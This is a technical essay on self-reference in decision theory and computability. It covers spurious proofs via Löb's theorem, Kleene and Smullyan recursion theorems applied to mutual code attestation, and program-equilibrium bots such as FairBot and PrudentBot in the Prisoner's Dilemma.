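Without the clauses that contradict proofs, an agent can go wrong even in a trivial problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of their environment, discusses a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The world program returns whatever the agent returns, 5 or 10. The agent searches for a proof that the $5 bill is better, and takes the $10 bill if it finds none. This version looks for one particular statement:

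```python
X = "(agent() == 5 implies world() == 5) and (agent() == 10 implies world() == 0)"

def world():
    return agent()

def agent():
    for p in range(LIMIT):
        if proves(p, X):
            return 5
    return 10
```

If the limit is large enough, the search succeeds and the agent takes the $5 bill, even though taking the $10 bill would pay 10 and not 0. The reason is Löb's theorem, which says that PA proves a statement X whenever it proves □X → X.

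1. Suppose that X has a proof. The search finds it, and `agent()` returns 5.
2. Then `world()` also returns 5, so the first half of X is true.
3. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of X has a false premise and is true as well.
4. Therefore, if X is provable, X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning from the code of the two programs, so PA ⊢ □X → X.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ X. The search finds a proof, and the agent returns 5.

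The program `confirm` halted for the same reason. The agent takes the $5 bill because it has proved that the $10 bill is worth nothing, which is true only because the agent takes the $5 bill. *Embedded Agency* calls this a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid, so the agent cannot find an error by thinking longer.

Step 1 assumes that the search finds the proof if one exists. With a length limit, this requires a version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof lengths. Nisan's formula has no limit, so the same error occurs without its first two clauses. For example, if action 1 gives 5 and action 2 gives 10, a proof that action 2 gives 0 makes its own conclusion true.

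The agent above is biased, since it takes the $5 bill only if it finds a proof. A fairer agent would accept any proof about the payoffs and act on the first one it found for each action. Its choice would then depend on the search order. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10 bill in this simple world, where the proofs of the true payoffs are very short.

But a more complicated world can reverse this. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a world that performs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is Wei Dai's proposal for agents that choose based on the logical consequences of their program's output.) The natural proof that this action pays 10 has to trace the calculation, so it is long. The spurious proof doesn't depend on the calculation, so its length hardly changes, and the agent may find it first.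 If the long calculation ends with a payoff of 0 instead, the agent may take the right action because of a spurious proof.

The same post describes an agent that does not search for proofs and only checks a proof it receives. If the proof correctly shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. A proof P cannot contain a statement about the agent's response to P, because P would have to contain its own text, so a program Q generates the proof instead. Q searches for a proof that action 1 is best for an agent that receives its proof from Q. By Löb's theorem Q finds one, and the agent takes action 1 for a payoff of 5, although the other action would give 10. Whoever selects the proofs can therefore lead an agent to a worse action even if the agent checks every proof for errors.

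Slepnev's 2010 agent takes the $10 bill, provided its limit is high enough for it to find the natural proofs. It keeps searching after the first suitable proof, so step 1 of the argument fails. Even if X is provable, the search also finds the theorem that returning 10 leads to 10, which is more than 5. A low spurious payoff does no harm, because the agent only uses the largest payoff it finds. A spurious payoff above 10 cannot occur in a consistent theory, because the agent would act on it and make it false.

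If the limit is too small, however, the agent may find only the payoff of the $5 bill and take it. Without a limit, the search needs another stopping condition, and then the order of the proofs matters again.

In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev's 2011 post, one reader suggests treating an implication as spurious if its premise has a disproof, or its conclusion a proof, that is shorter than any proof of the implication itself. The reply is that small changes to the proof system can make some proofs longer than others and so cause the same problem again. Any guarantee of correct behaviour would then depend on the details of how the agent lists proofs.

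### Contradicting proofs about oneself

Slepnev's post of 2011 instead gives a program the rule that Nisan later wrote into a formula. The program uses an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given statement. No ordinary program can replace it. The agent has three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that PA proves it leads to. If there is none for some action, give up.
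3. Take the action with the largest of these payoffs.

In Newcomb's problem, PA proves that taking one box leads to 1,000,000. If it also proved that taking one box leads to 42, it would prove that the agent does not take one box. By step 1 the agent would then take one box, so PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true, each action has only one provable payoff, and the agent takes one box. Slepnev first wrote that PA would be inconsistent, but a reader corrected this. The agent uses an oracle, so it is not an ordinary program, and PA may be unable to prove what it actually does.

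The rule also removes the spurious proof about the two bills. If X were provable, PA would prove that taking the $10 bill leads to 0. PA also proves that taking it leads to 10, so it would prove that the agent does not take it. The agent would then take it, and `world()` would return 10 rather than 0, making X false.

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) compares the rule to the diagonal argument for the halting problem. In the agent's case, the prediction it contradicts comes from its own proof system. If that system is sound, the agent never has to act against such a prediction, because the rule ensures that no proof of one exists.

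He also describes a version without an oracle. Suppose the natural proofs of the payoffs have length at most L, and the agent tries proofs in order of length. Before choosing, it examines all proofs up to a larger length M, and if one shows that it does or does not take some action, it does the opposite. If a proof no longer than L gave some action a spurious payoff, combining it with the natural proof would yield a proof, only slightly longer than 2L, that the agent does not take that action. If M is large enough to include the combined proof, the agent would take the action, and the system would be unsound.

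For instance, if the natural proofs take at most 500 characters, the agent has to examine all proofs of up to slightly more than 1,000 characters. The builder must therefore know L in advance. A commenter objects that M is part of the agent's code, so raising M could also lengthen the proofs about the agent and thus raise L. Vladimir_Nesov agrees that this can happen in general. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the natural proofs don't involve the agent's code.

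### An impossible payoff as a safeguard

An agent can follow the contradiction rule without a separate step for it. Slepnev's slides describe Newcomb's problem with sentences of arithmetic. A is true if the agent takes only the closed box. The agent gets the $1,000 exactly when ¬A is true and, because the predictor is perfect, it gets the $1,000,000 exactly when A is true. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it first checks whether PA proves that taking one box leads to it, and then whether PA proves that taking both boxes does.

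The best outcome, both sums of money, is impossible. So the statement that taking one box leads to it amounts to ¬A, and the corresponding statement for both boxes amounts to A. The agent's first two checks thus make it take one box if PA proves that it does not, and both boxes if PA proves that it takes one. If neither applies, it checks whether taking one box leads to the $1,000,000 alone. PA proves this, so the agent takes one box. The whole rule simplifies to

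A ↔ □¬A ∨ ¬□A,

where ∨ means "or". The level calculation from the previous section makes A true at level 0, false at level 1 and true at every later level. So A fails only if PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, which is the case that Nisan's assumption rules out.

Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) shows that such a safeguard is necessary for one class of agents. These agents have an oracle and check the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order. For each action, they record the first payoff that PA proves follows from it, and they take the action whose recorded payoff is highest.

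For any action, the payoff kept is either the true one or the first one on the list, because PA can prove a false payoff only if it also proves that the agent doesn't take the action. It then proves every payoff for the action, including the first on the list. The first entries therefore determine what the agent does. In the two-bill problem, with ties going to the $10 bill, three choices of first entries give the following results.

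| First payoff checked for the $5 bill | First payoff checked for the $10 bill | Payoffs kept for the two bills | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 and 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 10 | $10 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 and 10 | $10 |

In the first row, a proof that the agent does not take the $10 bill would make it keep 0 for that bill and take the $5 bill. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. In the second row, the agent takes the $10 bill after finding a spurious proof that the $5 bill is worth nothing. In the last row, both lists begin with a payoff higher than any the world can give. If PA proved that the agent didn't take one of the bills, the agent would keep 20 for it and then take a bill that PA had proved it does not take.

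Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent in this class is certain to take the best action in every such world only if all its lists begin with a value at least as high as every possible payoff. Starting the lists this way has the same effect as the contradiction rule. The result covers only agents that search in a simple, known order, but it suggests that the rule is more than a convenience.

### Objections to the rule

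Benson-Tilsen nevertheless finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own source code would keep the rule.

Another difficulty is deciding what else should be unpredictable. Vladimir_Nesov considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent, so the agent can simulate the predictor to learn its prediction. The agent then regards the contents of the closed box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor expects this and leaves the closed box empty.

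He suggests that the agent should also threaten to take both boxes if it finds a short proof that the predictor expects it to take one. The agent then couldn't treat the prediction as settled, but it might still prove that the prediction matches its action. He lists proving that this works as an open problem. In the comments, Wei Dai asks how an agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable this way. The reply is that the post collects uses of one trick and does not offer a complete decision procedure.

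The rule is also hard to apply when an agent works with probabilities instead of proofs. Such an agent would estimate the payoff of an action by assuming that it takes the action, which requires dividing by zero if it is certain that it won't. The obvious counterpart of the rule is to take any action with probability zero. But according to Benson-Tilsen, in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this may only raise the probability to an infinitely small amount.

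No real agent can be sure that its hardware works. *Embedded Agency* argues that this uncertainty does not make the rule unnecessary, because it makes the estimates possible but doesn't ensure that they are sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it imagines going right, it imagines being damaged, along with the other bad consequences of damage. It therefore goes left, even if the right path is better.

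An agent that deliberately tries each action from time to time can do better, because over many similar games it can learn what each action leads to. In Newcomb's problem, though, the agent makes its choice twice, once in the prediction and once in the act. Slepnev accepts that random choices would solve the problem if both copies always made the same random choice, but he considers that assumption too strong.

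## Building programs that refer to one another

An agent sometimes needs another program's source code as well as its own, and that program may need the agent's. Suppose programs A and B exchange confidential data, and each must first check that the other is running the right code. The obvious method is to store a *hash* of B's source code in A. A hash is a short value computed from a text, and in practice it changes whenever the text changes. A can then hash the source code of any program that contacts it and compare the result with the stored hash.

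If B also stores a hash of A, the programmer can never finish. Writing B's hash into A changes A's text, and so its hash. The hash of A stored in B is then out of date, and correcting it changes B's hash, so the programmer has to edit A again. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, points out that storing hashes works as long as the references do not form a circle. If A refers to B but B does not refer to A, the programmer can finish B first.

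If A and B each contain the other's hash, each hash depends on the other, much as the file that had to contain its own checksum depended on itself. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to find a pair of hashes that works. But A doesn't have to contain B's hash if A can compute it.

### One template for the whole family

Raymond Smullyan extended Kleene's theorem to several programs. Let f₁, ..., f_k be computable functions that each take k source codes and an input y. Then there are programs e₁, ..., e_k such that, for every i from 1 to k and every y,

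φ_{e_i}(y) = f_i(e₁, ..., e_k, y).

Each program can thus compute with the source code of every member of the family, including its own. The proof treats the family as one program with an extra input i that selects a member.

1. Let F(x, i, y) = f_i(s(x, 1), ..., s(x, k), y), where s(x, i) is the program x with the number i fixed as its first input. F is computable.
2. Kleene's theorem, applied to programs with the two inputs i and y, gives a program e with φ_e(i, y) = F(e, i, y).
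3. Let e_i = s(e, i).
4. Then φ_{e_i}(y) = φ_e(i, y) by the s-m-n theorem. This equals F(e, i, y), which is f_i(e₁, ..., e_k, y).

All k programs consist of the same text e with a different number filled in. The following Python program uses this idea for a family of two.

```python
n, s = 1, 'n, s = %r, %r\nprint(s %% (3 - n, s))'
print(s % (3 - n, s))
```

The first program prints a second program, which starts with `n, s = 2` and is otherwise identical. The second program prints the first. The variable `s` is the shared template, `n` is the program's own number and `3 - n` is the other program's number. If the programmer applies a hash function to `s % (3 - n, s)`, both in the second line and in the template, each program prints the hash of the other. Neither program's text contains a hash, so no stored value can go out of date.

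The members can also have different tasks. The template then contains the code for every task, and each program uses its number to select the part it runs.

### Machines that check each other's code

Imamura uses the theorem for *remote attestation*, in which one computer proves to another which code it is running. Hardware or system software hashes the code and signs the result. The other computer checks the signature and compares the hash with the value it expects. In mutual attestation, each computer checks the other, so each needs the other's correct hash.

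Some existing systems avoid the circle by relying on a third party that everyone must trust to approve and distribute the hashes. Others run the same program on every machine, so each machine can read the expected hash from its own attestation, but every machine must then carry the code for all the roles. Imamura also describes MAGE, a 2022 system for Intel processors that gives every member partly computed hashes of all the others. The processor hashes the section containing this shared data last, so any member can complete the calculation for any other. This method depends on how the processor computes hashes.

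Imamura instead solves Smullyan's equations, taking f_i to be the behaviour of machine i, including its checks on the others. The method requires the hash to be a fixed computable function of the source code. Each machine can then reconstruct the others' source code and compute the expected hashes itself.

A translator called PyReflect carries out the construction for Python. The programmer supplies a list of named program bodies. Wherever a name appears in a body, it stands for the complete source code of that program. PyReflect replaces each such name with a call to a function, here called `render`, and writes one file for each program. The file has five parts:

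- a fixed header
- a line with the name of this program
- a block of data, the same in every file, that contains all the bodies, the header and the code of `render`
- the code of `render`
- the body of this program

To reconstruct program M's file, `render` takes the pieces from the data block and puts M's name in the second part. The data block does not contain a copy of itself. As in a quine, `render` uses the block twice, once as a source of code and once as data to copy.

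In the first demonstration, two Python scripts, A and B, agree on a secret key and then check each other. A reconstructs B's source code, hashes it, and computes what the security chip in B's machine should report. B's chip signs its report together with details of the current session. A accepts B only if the report matches the expected one, and B checks A in the same way.

By default, the demonstration simulates the chip in software, and each script submits the hash of its own file. A valid report therefore does not prove that the hash came from the script that is running. Imamura says a trusted part of the operating system should take the measurement in real use. The demonstration shows that the scripts can derive each other's hashes, but not that this setup is secure.

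The second demonstration uses AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines on Amazon's servers. Here the measurement covers an image built from the source code, so A has to rebuild B's image and get the same bytes. Ordinary build tools often include timestamps or fetch whatever version of a component is current, which changes the result. Imamura therefore uses Nix, a build system that can hold these inputs constant, and a second translator called NixReflect. NixReflect produced two source files of 3.4 kilobytes each from a template of 0.9 kilobytes. Each enclave rebuilt the other's image and derived the correct values, but the enclaves only displayed these values and did not exchange attestations.

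Over ten runs, the first enclave took 0.069 seconds on average to reconstruct and hash the other's source code, and 6.853 seconds, about a hundred times as long, when it also rebuilt the image. The shorter time is close to the limit of what the experiment could measure. So almost all of the time goes to the task f, and very little to the construction that supplies the source code. These enclaves did nothing except rebuild each other, and Imamura expects larger programs to take longer. A separate machine could build the image in advance and certify which source it came from, but A would then have to trust that machine's hardware.

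Updating one program also requires the operator to redeploy the whole family. The shared data contains every program's body, so changing one program changes every file and every hash.

Imamura's remedy is to use the shared template only where references form a circle. Suppose A and B refer to each other, A also refers to C, and C refers to neither. The programmer can finish C first, write its hash into A, and apply Smullyan's theorem to A and B alone. Later changes to A then don't affect C, although changes to C still affect both A and B. In larger families, the programmer groups programs that refer to one another directly or indirectly, and completes each group after the groups it depends on.

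In all of these examples, A only reads, hashes or builds B's source code, and never waits for B's output. If A ran B and B ran A, both programs would still exist by Smullyan's theorem, but neither would halt. This failure to halt becomes a problem when A's action is supposed to depend on B's action.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

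| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. But each player gets 0 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

Now suppose the players submit programs instead. Each program reads the source code of the other and returns C for cooperate or D for defect. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player can gain by submitting a different program. This game has more equilibria than the previous one, because a player who changes their program may also change what the opponent's program does. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies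 the definition to any number of players and also considers matches over several rounds, where a program can respond to earlier moves.

The players don't need Smullyan's theorem, because each program receives the opponent's text y as input and gets its own text x from Kleene's theorem. A player can write any computable rule f(x, y) and apply the translator `kleene` to it.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

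The simplest cooperative rule compares the two texts.

```python
clique = kleene("lambda x, y: 'C' if y == x else 'D'")
eval(clique)(clique)          # 'C'
```

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each proposed it in the 1980s. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0, so the two copies are in equilibrium. Comparing texts takes finitely many steps, so CliqueBot always returns an action.

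The disadvantage is that the wording of the program matters. A second programmer might write the comparison the other way round:

```python
clique2 = kleene("lambda x, y: 'C' if x == y else 'D'")
eval(clique)(clique2)         # 'D'
eval(clique2)(clique)         # 'D'
```

Renaming a variable has the same effect. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula of recursion theory. These two versions would not recognise each other.

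If we add a space to the end of `clique`, the edited program still computes the original text, without the space, so it cooperates with the original. The original defects because the edited program's text differs from its own, so the edited program gets −1. Two edited copies defect against each other, since neither copy's text matches the text that the other computes.

A player could add a list of acceptable opponents. But LaVictoire and colleagues object that two programs would still cooperate only if their programmers had anticipated each other.

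### Simulating the opponent

A program can ignore the opponent's wording by running the opponent and copying its action.

```python
mimic = kleene("lambda x, y: eval(y)(x)")
eval(mimic)("lambda y: 'C'")  # 'C'
eval(mimic)(mimic)            # never returns a value
```

When `mimic` meets a copy of itself, each program runs the other without end. If a and b are the two actions, the rule requires a = b and b = a. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy these equations, but neither program ever returns an action.

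In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to end the regress. With some small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately, and otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the simulated move. When two such programs play each other, they start a chain of simulations in which each run has probability ε of being the last. If ε is 0.1, the chain has ten runs on average. The last run cooperates, the run before it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both programs cooperate.

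A program that always defects will sometimes exploit this one, but it would earn more by cooperating. With the payoffs above, an opponent that cooperates with probability p receives 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p on average. If ε is 0.1, this is 0.3 for an opponent that always defects and 2 for one that always cooperates. If ε is below 2/3, always cooperating is the best reply.

With three players, the method can fail to halt. A program that simulates both opponents starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2, so the number of simulations tends to grow. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same random sequence, which determines in advance how many levels of simulation a program may use. Each simulated program gets a later part of the sequence and therefore fewer levels.

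Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can give the players any payoffs they could reach by independent choices, as long as each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves if the others tried to minimize their payoff. Cooper and colleagues obtain a similar result for programs that simulate one another and have access to shared random numbers, but each player must get strictly more than this minimum. They also prove that simulation cannot produce all of Tennenholtz's equilibria without shared random numbers.

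### Proving that the opponent cooperates

FairBot, another program from the 2014 paper, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. It does not run the opponent. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is less clear what happens when two FairBots meet, since each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Take two versions of FairBot that may differ in wording. Let a be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and b the statement that the second cooperates with the first. By the definition of the programs,

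a ↔ □b  
b ↔ □a.

PA then proves each of the following.

1. □b → a and □a → b, from the two equivalences.
2. □(a ∧ b) → □a ∧ □b, because a proof of "a and b" gives a proof of each.
3. □(a ∧ b) → a ∧ b, from steps 1 and 2.
4. a ∧ b, from step 3 by Löb's theorem.

So both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev.

The equations a = b and b = a for `mimic` had two solutions, but the equations for FairBot have only one. In the calculation with levels from the section on proof systems, □a and □b are both true at level 0, so a and b are true there too. They are then true at level 1, and so on at every level.

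The outcome depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. A more trusting program cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects. If a and b are now the statements that the first and second of two such programs defect, the equations are again a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, so by the same argument both programs defect.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives a program equilibrium for FairBot. It uses Löb's theorem to show that the pair cooperates, then checks that neither player can gain by switching programs. A player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets at most 0, because FairBot defects too, and one who switches to a program that cooperates gets at most 2, which the player already had.

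Barasz and colleagues prove that FairBot treats two opponents alike whenever PA proves that they behave alike, even if their code is written differently. The same holds for a class of programs that decide by what PA can prove about their opponents' actions. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different axiom systems, as long as the systems have enough in common for the argument from Löb's theorem to work.

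However, FairBot gets 2 against a program that always cooperates, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore add a second test and call the result PrudentBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if both PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA + ¬□⊥ proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

The second test needs the stronger theory. There is no proof that a program that always defects will cooperate, so FairBot defects against it. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, since it would then prove its own consistency. PA + ¬□⊥ can, so FairBot passes the test. PrudentBot's rule against FairBot then reduces to a ↔ □b, and the two programs cooperate as before.

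The table gives the payoff to the program in each row against the program in each column.

| | Always C | Always D | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Always D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

CliqueBot is the only opponent against which another program in the table does better than PrudentBot. But no program is best against every possible opponent, because for any program X somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues also caution that they have shown only that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. They assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the computations might be far too long to carry out.

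### The arithmetical agent against its copy

The formula agent from the previous section can also play the Prisoner's Dilemma against itself. It still receives the code of the world, which here describes the game, but it now also receives a number, 0 or 1, for the player it represents. Action 1 is cooperating and action 2 is defecting. The first two clauses still make the agent act contrary to any proof about its action. The third makes it cooperate if PA proves a higher exact payoff for cooperating. By default, it defects.

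Let A₀ and A₁ be the actions of the two copies, and let E be the statement A₀ = A₁. We now show that both copies cooperate.

1. Suppose that E is provable. Then PA also proves that each player gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, since the other copy does the same.
2. The condition in the third clause therefore holds for both players.
3. Since PA proves that the two actions are equal, any proof about one action gives a proof about the other. So each of the first two clauses applies to both players or to neither.
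4. The two copies therefore take the same action. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA ⊢ □E → E.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E, and the condition in the third clause does hold for both players.
6. If PA + ¬□⊥ is consistent, the first two clauses never apply, so both copies cooperate.

The agent defects against a program that always cooperates, because PA proves that the payoff is 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. The definition gives sensible actions in both games. The argument assumes that the game treats the two players alike, and, as before, no program can run this agent.

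### Proofs of limited length

FairBot has the same difficulty, because it has to defect when no proof exists, and an unlimited search would then never end. A version that can run has to stop after checking all proofs of at most k symbols. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. This theorem implies that two copies of the limited FairBot cooperate if k is large enough.

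Duclaux and colleagues have checked this result in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. Their proof shows that a sufficient k exists but does not compute one, so a builder does not yet know how large to make the limit. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit value as an open problem and asks whether this value grows only polynomially with the length of the programs. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network.

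Some matches have a definite outcome for every k. Suppose the limited FairBot plays against the trusting program with the same limit. Duclaux and colleagues use a proof system whose axioms treat the symbols for cooperate and defect alike, so exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The exchange also turns each of the two programs into the other. Their searches therefore both succeed or both fail:

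- If both succeed, FairBot cooperates and the trusting program defects. This is impossible in a sound system, because FairBot has found a proof that the trusting program cooperates.
- If both fail, FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates. This must be the outcome.

The match had been an open problem since 2022.

Matches are harder to settle when one program has to prove that another program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against itself. The program cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. Such a proof would make its own conclusion false, so a sound system does not contain one. The program therefore defects, but any proof that it does must be longer than k symbols. Proving that a search has failed can thus require a longer proof than any the search examined.

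This leaves undecided the match between the limited FairBot and a program that searches for a proof that its opponent's text is identical to a particular program's, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. The second program cooperates with FairBot, whose text differs from that particular program's. To cooperate in return, FairBot needs a proof of this with at most k symbols, and the proof has to show that the other program's search, with the same limit k, fails. Duclaux and colleagues connect the outcome to the open question in logic of how long a proof must be to show that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction.

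They also simulated populations of eight programs, including the limited FairBot, in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Two of the matches depend on the same open question of whether the required proofs fit within the limit. Every population the researchers sampled ended in full cooperation when they assumed that the proofs do not fit, and 95.9 per cent did when they assumed that the proofs do.

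## Whether the circularity can be avoided

One could take the recursion theorems to show that circular equations about oneself are unavoidable. That could mean three things:

1. For every computable rule about a program's own source code, some program follows the rule.
2. A programming language that can express substitution in texts cannot exclude such programs.
3. Ordinary agents in ordinary decision problems face circular equations.

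The first claim is Kleene's theorem. The second follows from its proof, which builds the program from the rule, a substitution and a quoted text. The claim about ordinary agents is not a theorem of computability theory, because Kleene's theorem does not mention payoffs or predictors. It needs these premises:

- The agent's output affects the payoff in some other way than through the act itself, for example because a predictor or a copy computes the same output.
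- The agent has to work out this dependence, because its builder did not know the world program in advance.
- The agent chooses by reasoning about what follows from its own output.

Without a predictor or a copy of the agent, the payoff is an ordinary function of the action. If the builder knows that the agent will face Newcomb's problem, the program `lambda y: 1` gets the $1,000,000 without proving anything. But *What a reduction of “could” could look like* asks for an agent that does well in many worlds without advance knowledge of them. An agent that acts from habit can also face a reliable predictor, but it doesn't solve an equation when it acts.

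To escape the circularity, a designer could restrict the programming language or change how the agent evaluates its actions.

### Forbidding access to the source code

A language designer could remove every feature that lets a program read its own text, such as opening its source file. This would not affect the function `kleene`, which only quotes and joins texts. A program that can quote and join texts can reconstruct its own text.

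Conversely, built-in self-access does not let programs compute anything new. Jones describes an experimental language with a constant `*` whose value is the text of the running program. Let R be an interpreter for this language, written in ordinary Python. For any program p that uses `*`, the text s(R, p) is an ordinary program that contains R and p. Whenever R reaches `*`, it supplies p, so s(R, p) computes the same function as p.

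This translation preserves the function but not the self-reference. In the experimental language, the program `*` outputs its own text, a single character. The translated program also outputs `*`, but its text is much longer. To preserve the self-reference, a programmer can replace `*` with an input x and apply `kleene`. The resulting program outputs its own text, which is longer than one character, so it computes a different function.

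The designer would have to give up substitution to exclude self-reference. Kavvos mentions numberings of the computable functions in which the s-m-n theorem or Kleene's theorem fails. In 1958, Richard Friedberg constructed a numbering in which every partial computable function has exactly one program. Under the rule f(x, y) = φ_{x+1}(y), a program should behave like the program whose number is one higher. This rule is computable, but no program in Friedberg's numbering follows it, because programs e and e + 1 never compute the same function.

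Friedberg's language can still compute every function that Python can. But no program can carry out the edit s for it, since Kleene's theorem would then hold. Programmers would therefore have no general mechanical way to fix an input of a program at a chosen value. They also could not add a comment, because the commented text would be a second program for the same function, which the language does not allow.

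### Allowing only programs that halt

A less drastic restriction is to allow only programs that halt. One example is a subset of Python in which programs handle only numbers, strings and lists, no function calls itself, and `eval` is missing. The only loops are `for` loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Every program in this language halts.

Kleene's theorem still holds. If the language can express a rule f, it can also combine f with the substitution s, which is a simple edit, so the earlier proof applies unchanged. The theorem now covers only the rules that the language can express, and the program e always halts. Jones carries out the proof in an even weaker language, which has no loops or tests and in which a program's running time does not depend on the size of its input.

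Rogers's theorem fails. Let F turn a program x into the program `lambda y: 1 + (x)(y)`, which runs x and adds 1 to the output. (If the output is a text, we use the number that encodes it.) The transformation F is an edit, so the language can express it. A fixed point e would have to satisfy

φ_e(y) = φ_e(y) + 1

for every y. In full Python, a program that runs forever satisfies this equation. Here φ_e(y) is always a number, and no number equals itself plus 1.

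Kleene's theorem gives another proof that the language has no self-interpreter, as Cantor's argument already showed. If the language had an interpreter U for its own programs, it could express the rule f(x, y) = U(x, y) + 1. Kleene's theorem would then give a program e satisfying the impossible equation U(e, y) = U(e, y) + 1.

Kavvos reports that Samuel Moelius, in a 2009 thesis, compared versions of the recursion theorem and concluded that Kleene's is more natural and general.

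The restriction excludes programs that run their opponent, such as `mimic`, and programs that search without a limit, such as `confirm`. It allows the agent that searches for proofs about payoffs up to a length limit. That agent's rule edits texts and checks whether each number below `LIMIT` encodes a suitable proof. Loops of fixed length are enough for this, so `kleene` turns the rule into an agent within the language. The world program for Newcomb's problem also belongs to the language if it contains the agent's text twice instead of receiving the agent as a function. Both programs halt, and the agent still chooses by proving statements about its own output.

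Restricting agents to a smaller language in which every program halts makes them easier to predict, which makes Newcomb's problem easier to set up. No predictor that always halts can be right about every Python program. But an interpreter written in full Python halts on every agent from the smaller language and returns its action, so it predicts these agents perfectly. None of them can contain this interpreter and do the opposite of what it predicts.

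### Replacing calls to the agent by constants

An agent could also try to avoid reasoning about its own code by treating itself as a constant. A commenter on Vladimir_Nesov's post proposes that the agent replace the calls to itself in the world program with each possible action in turn, run the result, and take the action with the highest payoff. In Newcomb's problem, this gives 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, so the agent correctly takes only the closed box.

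In reply, Vladimir_Nesov points to the variant in which the predictor runs `agent2()`, which returns the same value as `agent()` but looks different.

```python
def world2():
    closed = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1_000_000
    return closed + (1_000 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The method replaces only the call to `agent()`.

| Value of `agent2()` | Payoff with `agent()` replaced by 1 | Payoff with `agent()` replaced by 2 |
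|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 |

Action 2, taking both boxes, appears to pay 1,000 more whatever `agent2()` returns, so the agent chooses it. `agent2()` also returns 2, and the payoff is 1,000. If the agent had taken one box, `agent2()` would have returned 1 and the payoff would have been 1,000,000.

The table applies only if `agent2()` finishes. If `agent2()` is a reworded copy that uses the same method, it has to run the world program, which calls `agent2()` again, so neither program ever returns an action.

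Giving the world program an explicit input for the action does not help. In `world3(action)`, the input determines which boxes the agent takes, while `agent2()` still makes the prediction. Vladimir_Nesov warns that such an input makes it tempting to consider only the dependence on `action`, although the prediction matters just as much. He recommends putting the agent's code back in place of the input, ignoring where the parts were joined, and working out all the dependences from the complete program.

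Slepnev's agent can do this for `world2()` if it finds a proof that `agent()` and `agent2()` return the same value. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* asked what else the agent adds to the simpler method of replacing calls. Slepnev replied, "Admittedly, not much". He had wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider actions it will not take.

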